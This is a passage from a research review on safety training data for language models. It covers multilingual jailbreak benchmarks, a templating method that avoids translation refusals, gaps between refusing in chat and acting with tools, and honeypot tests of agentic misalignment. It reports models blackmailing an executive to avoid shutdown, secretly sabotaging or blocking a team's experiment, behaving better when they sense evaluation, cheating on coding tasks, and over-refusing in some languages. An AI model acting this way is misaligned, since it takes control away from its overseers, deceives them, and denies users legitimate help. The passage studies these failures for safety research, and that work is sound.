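Training does not necessarily strengthen the shared machinery. When Miao and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning on all of Qwen's parameters, the attack success rate on MultiJail, now averaged over twelve languages, fell only from 28.1% to 24.5%. Their targeted method lowered it to 8.3%. Ordinary fine-tuning worked much better on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, lowering the rate from 31.9% to 8.9%. The benefit of multilingual data therefore depends on both the training method and the model.

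The targeted method had little effect on over-refusal. On XSTest, refusals of harmless requests fell slightly for Gemma and Llama but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% for Qwen. XSTest's prompts are in English, so these results can't show whether the models became overcautious in Bengali or Swahili.

### From a seed request to a localized one

Machine translation of harmful requests has a practical obstacle, which is that well-aligned models often refuse to translate them. It also carries English-speaking culture along. A Swahili translation of a request about a British political party is still about Britain. Neuwinger and colleagues designed the pipeline behind their dataset, MSafeTemp, to solve both problems. It works as follows, with the forged reference as an illustration:

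1. **Make a template.** A model replaces the short phrases that make a seed request harmful with labelled blanks. "Write a job reference in my former manager's name without telling her" might become "Write DOCUMENT in my former manager's name CONDITION".
2. **Translate the template.** The model translates the words around the blanks. It rarely refuses, because the template no longer asks for anything harmful. A second model checks the translation, and the first repairs any passages that fail.
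3. **Reword it.** The model writes two paraphrases, giving three templates per seed in each language.
4. **Fill the blanks harmfully.** Each template gets up to five sets of harmful phrases, written directly in the target language, such as "a medical certificate" and "without her knowledge".
5. **Fill the blanks harmlessly.** The same template with "a job reference" and "for her to check and sign" becomes a benign look-alike.
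6. **Add local entities.** For each language, the model compiles a "cultural card" of groups, organisations, events and institutions. Where an entry suits a blank, the model writes a new version around it. A Swahili version might ask for a forged letter from a village chief.

The harmless look-alikes were the hardest to produce. The checking model accepted only 52% of the candidates for the training dataset. It accepted 61% for a separate test dataset, where about three-quarters of the rejected candidates were still unsafe. It also found a suitable local entity for only 28% of the templates.

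Three templates with five fillings each give up to 15 harmful variants per seed and language. With 2,500 seeds and 44 languages, the maximum is 1.65 million variants, and the released dataset comes close to that. Neuwinger and colleagues stopped at 15 because more paraphrases or fillings brought "diminishing gains in diversity and quality". They give no figures for this, and the remark is about the prompts, not the safety of models trained on them, so it doesn't show how many variants a developer should use.

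Across a seed's three templates, each blank received an average of 14.0 fillings per language, of which 12.5 were different. Local entities repeat much more, because each card has only 19 to 68 entries. About 2,300 distinct entities fill 122,000 localized blanks.

### Translated and localized prompts as tests

Neuwinger and colleagues tested open models on the prompts before training any. One set of tests starts from 200 direct requests and covers 60 languages. The other starts from 500 requests, nearly all disguised, and covers 44 languages. The table compares the English seeds with translated prompts that have generic fillings and with prompts that mention local entities.

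| Harmful answers (%) | Direct, English seed | Direct, translated | Direct, localized | Disguised, English seed | Disguised, translated | Disguised, localized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 11.9 | 2.8 | 10.7 | 10.8 |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5 | 13.0 | 6.0 | 3.2 | 14.2 | 9.3 |
| Apertus 8B | 8.5 | 10.1 | 12.2 | 4.3 | 10.5 | 8.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 1.3 |
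| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 6.7 | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Olmo gave no harmful answers to the direct English seeds, but in other languages it gave harmful answers to about one in seven. Testing only in English would have made it look perfectly safe. Llama was most vulnerable in English, and Qwen was safe in every language tested.

Translated prompts also have new fillings, which could explain some of the difference from the seeds. Refilled templates in English provide a check. On the disguised requests, Olmo gave harmful answers to 2.8% of the English seeds, 4.1% of the refilled English prompts and 10.7% of prompts across all languages, so language accounted for most of the increase.

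Llama appears safer in Dutch and Hungarian than in English, probably because it refuses indiscriminately in those two languages. On the disguised set it gave harmful answers to 11.9% of English prompts but only 1.2% of Dutch ones and 0.6% of Hungarian ones. It also refused 1.3% of the harmless prompts in English, 50% in Dutch and 47% in Hungarian. Olmo had the opposite problem in Swahili, giving harmful answers to 19.1% of harmful prompts and refusing almost none of the harmless ones. A gap between languages can therefore reflect a general tendency to refuse as much as a failure to recognise harm.

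Localized prompts were usually less effective than translated ones at eliciting harmful answers, but the two columns cover different mixes of requests because only a minority of templates could take a local entity. Neuwinger and colleagues made a better comparison in twelve languages by keeping the requests and the template's wording the same. On average, local entities made almost no difference. The 8-billion-parameter Apertus model gave harmful answers to 11.2% of prompts with generic fillings and 13.1% of prompts with local entities, while Olmo did so for 14.0% and 13.3%.

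Using local entities changed which requests succeeded. In one German example, a template asks for a message urging a group to join in harassment. The smaller Olmo 3 model refused all five generic versions, including one that called on football fans to harass a referee, but complied when the request named a real far-right movement and made naturalized citizens the targets. More generally, of the requests that a model answered with either generic or local fillings, fewer than half succeeded with both. Local entities accounted for about 45% of the failures that only one kind of filling exposed.

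Neuwinger and colleagues take this as evidence that localized data finds failures that translation misses. To support that inference, they would need to report how much the failures found by two different sets of generic fillings overlap, and they do not. Many templates fail with some fillings and not others, and testing one filling per template missed about half of the vulnerable templates. Any new set of fillings would therefore find new failures. A near-even split between local and generic fillings is roughly what chance would produce, so the test supports varying the entities but not making them local.

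### Training on all the variants together

Neuwinger and colleagues fine-tuned several chat models on a mixture with about 208,000 harmful prompts, 201,000 harmless look-alikes and short harmless requests, and 1.85 million general instructions. They then applied DPO, using each model's own answers. The table gives results on the direct requests in 60 languages, along with scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

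| Model and stage | Harmful answers, all languages (%) | Over-refusal, all languages (%) | Over-refusal, English (%) | GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3 | 10.3 | 20.8 | 63.3 |
| After fine-tuning | 3.0 | 13.4 | 10.2 | 50.3 |
| After DPO | 1.4 | 6.3 | 6.2 | 51.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9 | 4.5 | 6.4 | 84.0 |
| After fine-tuning | 1.7 | 14.1 | 6.4 | 67.9 |
| After DPO | 2.0 | 5.3 | 5.8 | 68.5 |
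| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5 | 2.7 | 10.3 | 83.0 |
| After fine-tuning | 4.3 | 28.4 | 10.3 | 75.6 |
| After DPO | 2.9 | 19.8 | 10.1 | 76.2 |

Fine-tuning cut harmful answers by at least 70% in all three models. Over-refusal rose across languages but stayed level or fell in English, so a developer who checked only English would have missed the increase. Olmo's over-refusal rate rose from 3% to 28%, and DPO reversed only part of that rise. Some of this over-refusal may be less serious than it looks, because a second judge found that most of the new refusals were partial or hedged. All three models also became substantially worse at mathematics, and the researchers suggest that the general instructions in the mixture may not have been good enough.

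The test covers 16 languages that are absent from the training data. Harmful answers in those languages fell to nearly the same level as in the trained ones. This shows that a developer need not cover every language, although most new languages are likely to resemble one of the 44 in training in some way.

These runs don't show what each kind of variant contributed, because every run combines paraphrases, translations, generic fillings, local entities and look-alikes. The runs differ in the starting model, the training stage and whether they include general instructions. No run uses English alone, and none replaces the variants with an equal number of new seeds.

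The DPO data offers one indirect clue about local entities. To build it, the researchers sampled three answers from the fine-tuned Apertus model for each harmful training prompt, and kept the prompts that drew both a refusal and an unsafe answer. Dividing the number of pairs by the number of prompts gives the share of each type that still drew mixed answers: about 6% of undisguised requests, 3% of those in jailbreak wrappers, 2% of ordinary template prompts and 1% of localized ones. By this measure, requests with local entities gave the fine-tuned model the least trouble. They may have been easy from the start, or the training may have worked especially well on them.

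### What another language adds

Language is a crossed factor, like tense or attack style, so training only on English data leaves an error that more English examples cannot remove. The size of this error depends on how differently the model behaves across languages. The error was apparently small for the 8B Llama model, and well-understood English examples helped more than Latvian ones. It was large for the 70B Llama model and Qwen3, and examples in other languages added protection that English examples did not.

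A decisive experiment would hold the number of examples fixed. It could compare 2,889 English questions with the same questions spread over twelve languages, about 240 in each, and repeat this for several models. Neither RefusEU nor the work on safety pathways includes such a comparison, so for now the estimate of what language adds beyond more examples rests on the large final drop in the 70B results and on Qwen's gains from translated copies.

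A developer could cover many languages by writing each seed in only one or a few of them, which would take far fewer prompts than MSafeTemp's 44 versions of each seed. The transfer to 16 unseen languages suggests this would work, although nobody has tested it on these data. The developer would still need harmless requests in each language, because over-refusal differed so much between English and other languages.

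### When a new entity makes a new situation

Replacing one name with another usually adds depth of paraphrase. In MSafeTemp, Elena fills 2.7% of the blanks for people's names, and changing it to Marek would not affect why a request is harmful. Swapping one illegal drug for another normally wouldn't either.

Other substitutions change the reason for refusing. Urging football fans to harass a referee incites bullying, while urging an extremist movement to harass naturalized citizens also incites hatred against a minority. The second request adds breadth because a situation is new, roughly, when the reason for the right answer changes. Neuwinger and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty with their own labels, since every variant inherits the label of its English seed even when a local entity makes the request more serious. A substitution that makes the request harmless reverses the right answer,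 so it always creates a new situation.

Even substitutions that count as depth seem more useful than paraphrases. On direct requests, paraphrasing the template did not make models fail more often, but changing the filling often determined whether a model failed at all. In the variance formula, entities therefore account for more of the variation within a situation than wording does, which justifies using more fillings than paraphrases for each template. MSafeTemp has five fillings for each of three wordings, but its training runs do not show whether that is the right balance.

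## From chat advice to autonomous action: variety of settings

Translating a request or changing a name in it still leaves a user who asks and a model that answers in text. In the case of the job application that requires a reference, the model acts by itself. There is no harmful request to refuse, and the harm would come from what the model submits. Most safety data casts the model as an adviser, and some of what models learn from it carries over to acting with tools. How much depends on the model and, in the most detailed experiments so far, on whether the training answers give reasons.

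### Refused in chat, carried out with tools

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models matched requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. The models could only chat in one version, but in another they had tools, such as functions for placing trades, retrieving patient records and changing grades. The researchers used twenty fixed rules to decide whether a tool call was unsafe. The table shows how often each model refused harmful requests in chat, and how often it made an unsafe tool call on the requests it had refused. The last two columns give the rate of unsafe calls on those refused requests for two kinds of system prompt.

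| Model | Refused in chat (%) | Unsafe call on refused requests (%) | With a neutral system prompt (%) | With safety reminders (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75 | 52 | 63 | 39 |
| Mistral 7B | 44 | 29 | 25 | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76 | 23 | 37 | 11 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63 | 13 | 25 | 3 |
| Command R 7B | 67 | 10 | 8 | 4 |

Qwen and Llama refused almost equally often in chat, but Qwen's refusals were more than twice as likely as Llama's to fail to carry over to tool use. Command R looks safest mainly because it seldom used tools. It called one on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

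Some of the gap may come from wording. The tool versions name particular tools and tell the model to use them, while the chat versions don't mention tools. Bianchi and colleagues' models responded differently to harmful questions and harmful instructions even without tools. Gupta and colleagues accept that they cannot attribute the failures to tools alone.

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) found that all six models they tested sometimes refused a request in text while making the forbidden tool call. This still happened 219 times when the system prompt included safety reminders. Refusing in text and withholding an action therefore appear to be at least partly separate behaviours.

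In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) tested whether training models to refuse harmful requests in chat also changes how they use tools. They fine-tuned seven open models on 80 harmful requests with plain-text refusals and 80 ordinary examples. None of the 160 examples contained a tool call. They then gave the models a tool for fetching web pages and 296 new harmful requests, each with a relevant address. The share of these requests for which the model fetched the page fell by 20 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 55 for Hermes 3 and 62 for Mistral Nemo. All three still fetched pages for at least 95% of harmless requests.

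The other four runs went less well. The smallest Llama model fetched fewer pages for harmful requests but also for harmless ones. Two other models stopped using the tool on harmless requests, and the fourth produced strings of repeated tool-call markers. With one training run per model, it is hard to know whether the models or the training recipe caused these failures.

Fetching a page is also a mild action, and not fetching one doesn't guarantee a safe answer. Before any training, the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model fetched the page for only 8% of harmful requests but gave harmful answers to 67%, mostly from memory. The improvements after training are reductions in tool calls, so they don't show how many harmful answers remained. Still, training on a few dozen refusals that involved no tools changed how three models used a tool, which is more transfer than Gupta and colleagues' results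 suggest.

### The diagnosis of Claude 4

In these tests a user wants something harmful, whereas Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) examined cases in which the model has its own reason to misbehave. In the best-known scenario, a model with access to a company's e-mail learns that an executive plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Models from several developers threatened to expose him. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time.

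*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives a longer technical account of what Anthropic did next. It describes three possible explanations for this behaviour. The rewards in safety training might have encouraged it by accident, training for other abilities might have produced it as a side effect, or the safety data might not have covered situations like this one. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety data was ordinary chat without tools, so when the model had to act in a dramatic fictional company, it may have fallen back on what it had learned in pretraining about AIs in such stories.

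The results favour a gap in safety training over reinforcement learning rewards as the cause of the misbehaviour. Improving the safety data reduced the misbehaviour, and so did altering the model's expectations about AI characters without changing the safety data. Misbehaviour also kept falling during later reinforcement learning, which would be odd if the rewards had caused it. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged cancer research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which suggests that its safety training had partly attached to the Claude character.

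The first two pieces of evidence are about remedies, and a remedy can work without showing what caused the problem. The third is better evidence against bad rewards as the cause. It doesn't establish that the cause was a lack of tool use, and the most successful remedy casts some doubt on that explanation.

### Rehearsing the test or giving advice

Kutasov and colleagues measured the average rate of misbehaviour across three *honeypots*, staged scenarios in which the model can reach its goal by unethical means: blackmail, sabotaging research, and framing someone for a crime. Sonnet 4 chose the unethical option 22% of the time.

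The first experiment used training scenarios much like the tests. Claude generated tens of thousands of new honeypots, and a judge model kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well. Training on these reduced the rate of bad behavior on the tests only to 15%. Selecting transcripts with the model that scored answers in Claude's regular training worked even worse.

Kutasov and colleagues next changed the answers by adding instructions to the system prompt while generating them, such as to respect established rules, be open about uncertainty and leave final decisions to people. They deleted these instructions before training. The assistant's actions were as good as before, but it now tended to discuss the ethics of its choice. In one transcript it explains that altering performance data would be falsification, agrees that the performance measure is unfair, and plans to object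 through proper channels. Training on the best version of these answers lowered the rate to about 3%, and nearly tripling the data lowered it to about 1%. The results were similar when they repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each dataset.

In the last dataset, "difficult advice", a user faces a dilemma in which they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the assistant advises them. The dataset contains no honeypots. In a transcript chosen at random, the security architect for a power grid asks how far to raise the limit on automated defences that act without human approval. The assistant declines to name a figure, asks what caused an earlier blackout, suggests a tiered system, and says the decision belongs to the people responsible for the grid.

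| Training data | Tokens | Honeypots taken (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond Sonnet 4's own training | – | 22 |
| Honeypots, answers filtered for good behaviour | 30 million | 15 |
| Honeypots, answers that discuss values | about 29 million | 3 |
| The same, larger set | about 85 million | 1 |
| Advice to users | 3 million | 1 |

The advice data therefore matched the largest honeypot set with about 1/28 of the tokens. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score on an automated assessment of a wider range of misbehaviour, ahead of the models trained on either size of honeypot set.

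Anthropic's released models fit this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on synthetic honeypots and almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on the honeypots. The two models differ in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the controlled comparison.

### Better answers, more variety or more distance

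Kutasov and colleagues draw several lessons from these results, including that reasons matter more than actions, that data unlike the test generalizes better, and that diversity is crucial. The experiments support the first lesson much better than the other two.

Claude generated the advice data through a chain of prompts. It divided Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should think and behave, into sections, wrote scenarios for them, then reviewed and rewrote the users' messages. It drafted each answer with the relevant section in its system prompt, and a new instance of Claude rewrote the answer to follow that section more closely. Skipping the rewrite of the users' messages raised the rate to 2%, an increase within the margin of error, while skipping the rewrite of the answers raised it to 19%, almost as high as with no extra training.

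A few million tokens of ethical dilemmas in a new form had very little effect until the answers were good enough. With the honeypots, too, better answers to similar prompts lowered the rate from 15% to 3%. Del Pinal and colleagues found something similar in a small Mistral model, whose behaviour in untrained harm categories depended heavily on the values expressed in its training answers.

It is harder to say what the change of prompt contributed. The model had drafted the unrewritten advice answers with access to part of the constitution, and honeypot answers produced in much the same way had brought the rate down to 3%. At similar answer quality, then, the honeypots did far better than the advice, either because they resembled the test or because there was about ten times as much honeypot data. Rewriting the advice answers then made up the difference. Kutasov and colleagues don't report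 results for 3 million tokens of honeypots with rewritten answers, which would settle the question.

The wider assessment doesn't prove that distance from the test is an advantage in itself, because the advice data was further from the honeypots and also had more polished answers. The advice data was also distant only in form. The pipeline started from a summary of the behaviour that worried Anthropic, a model willing to take extreme action to advance its interests, and searched for relevant principles. The power-grid case is about how much an automated system should do without human approval, which is close to the moral question in the blackmail scenario.

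The advice result also doesn't show that variety of settings helps, because the data consists entirely of conversations with a user, the one setting that Claude 4's safety training already covered. If the model misbehaved because its safety data had no tools, as the diagnosis holds, more data without tools should not have fixed the problem. The older data probably had too few cases in which a worthwhile goal conflicts with rules or oversight, a narrower diagnosis that still fits the result. The advice data added breadth by supplying new situations in a familiar setting.

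It is unclear why training on advice should carry over to action. After such training, a model facing the blackmail scenario listed five options, rejected both threats and gossip, and accepted the shutdown as a legitimate company decision. Kutasov and colleagues think the model learns ethical reasoning from the data as well as correct answers. It may instead learn only to write out its options before acting, which makes a bad one easier to reject. The researchers had turned off the model's separate hidden reasoning in all these datasets, so the deliberation was in the visible answers and easy to imitate.

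### Tools that nobody needs

A separate experiment tested variety of settings more directly, by changing the setting and keeping the users' requests the same. Kutasov and colleagues trained an early version of Sonnet 4 with reinforcement learning on harmful requests and jailbreak attempts. The requests covered many topics but mostly came with a short system prompt or none. In some runs, they added tool definitions and longer, more varied system prompts, some of which described circumstances that seemed to justify helping. The tools were never useful for the request, and there was always a human user.

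Scores on the honeypots improved faster when the training mix included these altered versions. The effect was modest, described as "small but significant" in the results section but as a substantial reduction in misalignment in the introduction. The users' messages did not change, so new topics cannot explain the improvement. The tools and the system prompts changed together, so either could be responsible. Difficulty may also have played a part, because a system prompt that makes a harmful request look acceptable makes the case harder. Harder examples may have helped in Wu and colleagues' experiment on attack styles too.

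Even a small gain could make it worthwhile to attach a list of unused tools to existing requests. This takes almost no effort, and in reinforcement learning nobody has to write a new answer.

Training on data with tools doesn't always make a model safer. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic transcripts of multi-step tool use. The model then leaked confidential information more often in one of Anthropic's original scenarios. Removing the transcripts that contained harmful actions made no meaningful difference. The damage was narrow, since blackmail stayed below 3% and other tests found no scheming. But this result and the disappointing first honeypot dataset both show that choosing transcripts by whether the final action was acceptable leaves much of what a model learns from them uncontrolled.

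### Documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues also trained on text with no user or assistant. They began with a pretrained model, continued training on synthetic documents, and finished with a small amount of general chat data. They trained a comparison model without the documents. If Claude 4 had defaulted to science-fiction ideas of how AIs behave, training on better stories about AIs should help.

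None of the training texts were about blackmail or similar temptations, but a first set of 14 million tokens, written by a pretrained model with the constitution in its prompt, still significantly reduced misbehaviour on the honeypots. In the best result, a large mixture of stories and documents about the constitution lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The starting rate is higher than the 22% in the earlier experiments because it covers blackmail alone and comes from a model with very little safety training, so the two sets of results can't be compared directly.

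Blackmail clearly fell as the dataset grew. A mixture of more than 300 million tokens brought the rate down from over 60% to 25%, and it was still falling at 350 million. The smaller datasets differed slightly in composition, but Kutasov and colleagues doubt that this affected the trend much. Adding about 12,000 stories in which characters set boundaries, handle self-criticism or stay calm in difficult conversations reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether that theme mattered or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have worked as well.

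To get a broad range of documents, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude list about a hundred types, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, split each type into subtypes, and write several documents for each subtype. They told it to use a range of tones, including some critical of the constitution. Documents written like ordinary internet text worked best, along with open-ended discussions such as a student's report on a national constitution. They attribute part of the benefit to the variety of formats, but they report no run that used the same quantity of documents without the variety.

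One experiment compared documents with chat by converting each document into a user's question and an assistant's answer. The documents were better at teaching models what the constitution contains, but only slightly better on open-ended questions about values. Even after training on documents, models gave different answers when asked what "Claude" thinks and what "you" think, which suggests that they had learned facts about a character without fully adopting it.

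The benefit lasted through further training. The researchers prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of them trained on documents about the constitution, and put all four through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The versions that behaved better at the start remained better behaved than the others.

OpenAI had much less success with a similar amount of text. For *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), it trained a model the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens, from the dataset behind *Alignment Pretraining*. The documents describe AIs that choose an aligned action over a misaligned one. A second model was trained on documents in which the AI chooses the misaligned action, and a third on neither set. All three then had reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

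As in *Alignment Pretraining*, the documents about well-behaved AIs improved answers to multiple-choice questions about scenarios like those in the documents. When the models acted as agents, the three did not differ significantly on average. In chat, documents about badly behaved AIs generally raised alignment scores about as much as documents about well-behaved ones. Making the subject more prominent may therefore have mattered more than showing good behavior.

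Blackmail was an exception, where the model trained on good examples did behave better. Anthropic's fall from 65% to 19% also concerns blackmail, so the two companies' findings conflict less than they first appear to. Anthropic's documents were also more varied and contained much more explanation of why an AI would behave well. Other work pursues the same aim with different methods. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, reduced agentic misalignment with documents about a model's specification, and *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) uses rewards for beneficial behaviour.

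Kutasov and colleagues say that none of their methods replaces good reinforcement learning, and they don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to exploit faulty rewards if its training encourages that. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) supports their caution. It reports that training on synthetic documents does not protect a model from the broader misalignment that can follow once it learns to cheat for reward.

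### Training close to the test

One reason to train on honeypots is that a model trained mostly as a chatbot may later have to decide whether to evade human control, or what to do when its instructions conflict with its goals. It would be rash to assume that good behaviour in small tasks extends that far. Developers could include many versions of the most important decisions, so that a new case is likely to fall between familiar ones. They could also vary everything that should not affect the decision, such as the length of the conversation or the type of company, so that the model doesn't tie good behaviour to incidental details. If a small proportion of such examples is enough, including them has little downside.

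This argument has two weaknesses. If the rest of training rewards a model for pursuing one goal, a few examples that train it to conclude that it has another may lose their effect when it reasons about the conflict. A conversation can also differ from the training data in thousands of ways, and it is unclear how to tell which of them matter.

The main objection to training on scenarios like the test is that a good score is no longer evidence about situations outside the training data. Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a near-zero blackmail rate but misbehaved more often elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it removes little of the misalignment and makes the rest harder to detect.

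A model can also learn to recognise tests. Pan, an AI safety researcher, points to evidence in Anthropic's documentation that Sonnet 4.5 was much more likely than Sonnet 4 to remark that it was being evaluated, and that this seems to have improved its behaviour in the tests. Anthropic could not rule out that Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness", in a passage quoted in Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* (2025). Anthropic suspected a fairly benign mechanism, in which noticing a test reminds the model of its principles, but a model that needs the reminder may still behave worse without it.

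The honeypot training is a plausible cause of this awareness in Sonnet 4.5, but no published run isolates its effect. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of the testing organization Apollo Research says that, as he understands it, the model's awareness came mostly from alignment fine-tuning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026) warns that training on honeypots, or on examples that superficially resemble them, might cause such awareness, particularly if one pipeline generates both the training examples and the tests.

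If developers accept the objection and keep the most important decisions out of training so that they can test them honestly, the model has to handle those decisions by generalizing from less important ones. The advice data partly avoids this problem because it covers the moral question in one form and leaves another form for the test. The test still isn't entirely clean. Kutasov and colleagues used honeypot scores to guide their search through many variants of their datasets, so the winning dataset had an edge on those tests even though it contains nothing like them. This makes the wider assessment a useful check.

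A sensible compromise would be to train on some kinds of high-stakes decisions and reserve others for testing, using a different process to generate each group. This extends the principle Neuwinger and colleagues followed when they split their data by seed request.

### Newer tests and other models

Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has a perfect score on the original blackmail evaluation. That score means little for Haiku 4.5, because it was the other released model trained on synthetic honeypots. It means more for later models, but the test may also be becoming less informative. When *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran two of the published scenarios on recent models, including Claude and GPT models, none of 48 runs produced the harmful action. The researchers concluded that a real test would need harder, less widely known scenarios.

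Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for such scenarios in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. In one, an AI research agent objects to an experiment that its team has decided to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. No Claude model sabotaged it secretly, but Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or altered the work without permission in 13 of 20 runs and told the team. The later Opus 4.8 did the same in 5. Lynch and colleagues designed the scenario to provoke this behaviour, so the rates are weak evidence of how often it occurs in normal use. But they show that a model with a perfect blackmail score can still override the people it works for when the setting changes. Kutasov and colleagues said their tests might miss this kind of gap.

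All the experiments on advice and stories used Anthropic's own models, mostly small and medium-sized ones, and Kutasov and colleagues warn that other developers may get different results. By late 2026 nobody appeared to have repeated the advice experiment on an open model. In the closest follow-up, *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Olmo 3 and Qwen3 models on one value at a time and measured the effect on dozens of others. The similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted whether training on one would affect the other (a correlation of 0.05). The similarity of the models' internal activations when applying the values predicted it much better (0.45). A dataset whose text looks unlike a test may therefore still be close to it in the model's internal activations, which is another reason to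 be careful about attributing the advice data's success to its distance from the test.

A replication looks feasible. *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters* ran the blackmail scenario on small open models and found rates of 28% for Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters and 18% for Ministral with 8 billion, so training has room to lower them. The choice of model would matter, because the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had a rate of only 3% and three models never blackmailed. The system prompt would matter too, since adding three lines that instructed the model to use all available information, including personal information, raised the rates to 61% for Gemma and 68% for Ministral. An experiment on these two models could cross honeypots and advice with plain and rewritten answers, at 3 million tokens each, then test every version under both system prompts.

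## When narrow training changes values broadly

Anthropic's advice data contained no tools, yet training on it improved how a model behaved when it had tools. In other experiments, training data about one subject changed a model's behaviour on many others. If this works reliably, a developer can spend less on covering every topic. The evidence is fairly good for general traits such as honesty, but much weaker for specific rules and disguised harmful requests.

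### Fifteen traits in a twentieth of the training

OpenAI's *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* begins with a list of fifteen desirable traits, including truthfulness, corrigibility (staying open to correction and shutdown), planning for what could go wrong, and applying standards that would still look fair if the parties swapped places. A language model wrote conversations that each test one trait in one of twelve domains, such as health, law or engineering, along with criteria for grading the answer. In one conversation, a user wants to make the lights on 620 working warehouse robots look brighter by updating their firmware less than an hour before a VIP visit. A good answer suggests a way to avoid the update, or limits it to a few robots and includes a plan to reverse it.

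These conversations made up 5% of an otherwise ordinary reinforcement learning mixture. The researchers trained a baseline model on the ordinary mixture alone, using the same amount of compute. On new conversations of the same kind, the trait-trained model scored 0.607 and the baseline 0.406. The researchers also ran 53 independent evaluations of deception, health advice, cheating on tasks and other behaviour. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of them, significantly so on 30, and did significantly worse on 3. The average gain over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points.

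The gains depended on what the grader rewarded. Rewarding the traits improved scores on seven of ten representative evaluations. When the researchers rewarded general helpfulness on the same conversations, none of the ten improved significantly. Similarly, Kutasov and colleagues' advice data had little effect until they rewrote the answers.

Some of the improvement came from refusing more. Across the alignment evaluations, the trait-trained model refused 23.9% of prompts and the baseline 13.2%. In everyday chat the rates were 2.7% and 1.5%. OpenAI reports that on prompts neither model refused, the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, seven of those 20 measure the trained traits directly. On the other 13 the average gain works out at 0.06, and it is almost zero on the tests of scheming and of deception in the model's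 reasoning. Any improvement on those two tests apparently came from refusals. Refusing may be the right response there, but it is weaker evidence that the model is more honest. The average gain was also smaller, at 3.6 points, on the 16 evaluations that use data from real users.

### Training on health alone

In another run, the 5% consisted entirely of health conversations. This model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, with an average gain of 11.3 points. On coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, for example, its score for not cheating was 0.400, compared with 0.136 for the baseline. A third run left out health and science but improved answers to medical and mental-health questions about as much as the run that included them.

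The health-only model's average gain is larger than the 9.1-point gain from all twelve domains, but the two figures come from different sets of evaluations. OpenAI's researchers compared each model only with the baseline, although both had the same share of trait data. Their published scores allow a rough comparison on two tests. On the impossible coding tasks, the health-only model scored 0.400 and the twelve-domain model 0.364. On a general test of misalignment, they scored 0.877 and 0.881. The comparison is rough because the twelve-domain scores leave out prompts that the twelve-domain model or the baseline refused. There is no sign in these scores that the other eleven domains helped, but two tests are too few to rule out a benefit.

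The health data was also narrow in topic but varied in situation. One user asks whether a turmeric study the model cited earlier is real, while another might want to stop taking a sedative without seeing a doctor. The health-only run therefore suggests that a developer can do without breadth of topic, but it doesn't show that a few health situations in many wordings would have worked.

### Resistance to later pressure

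The researchers then tried to push the models towards bad behaviour, including with a prompt to act as a careless source of medical advice. This prompt lowered the baseline's average score on five health evaluations from 0.395 to 0.144, and the twelve-domain model's from 0.455 to 0.336. A prompt asking for careful medical advice raised both models' averages by about 0.09, so the twelve-domain model had not simply become less responsive to prompts.

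They also fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice. The table shows how far each score fell.

| Evaluation | No reinforcement learning | Beneficial-trait reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about the model's goals and values | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

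The trait-trained model also became worse at medicine, but the damage spread much less to other subjects. But the comparison model had no reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning might have given the same protection. OpenAI calls the result preliminary for that reason in its summary of the study.

### Documents before demonstrations

In *model spec midtraining*, the developer tells the model what its later training examples are supposed to mean. Li, Wichers and colleagues continued training a pretrained model on synthetic documents about its specification, a statement of how it should behave and why. They then fine-tuned it on demonstrations.

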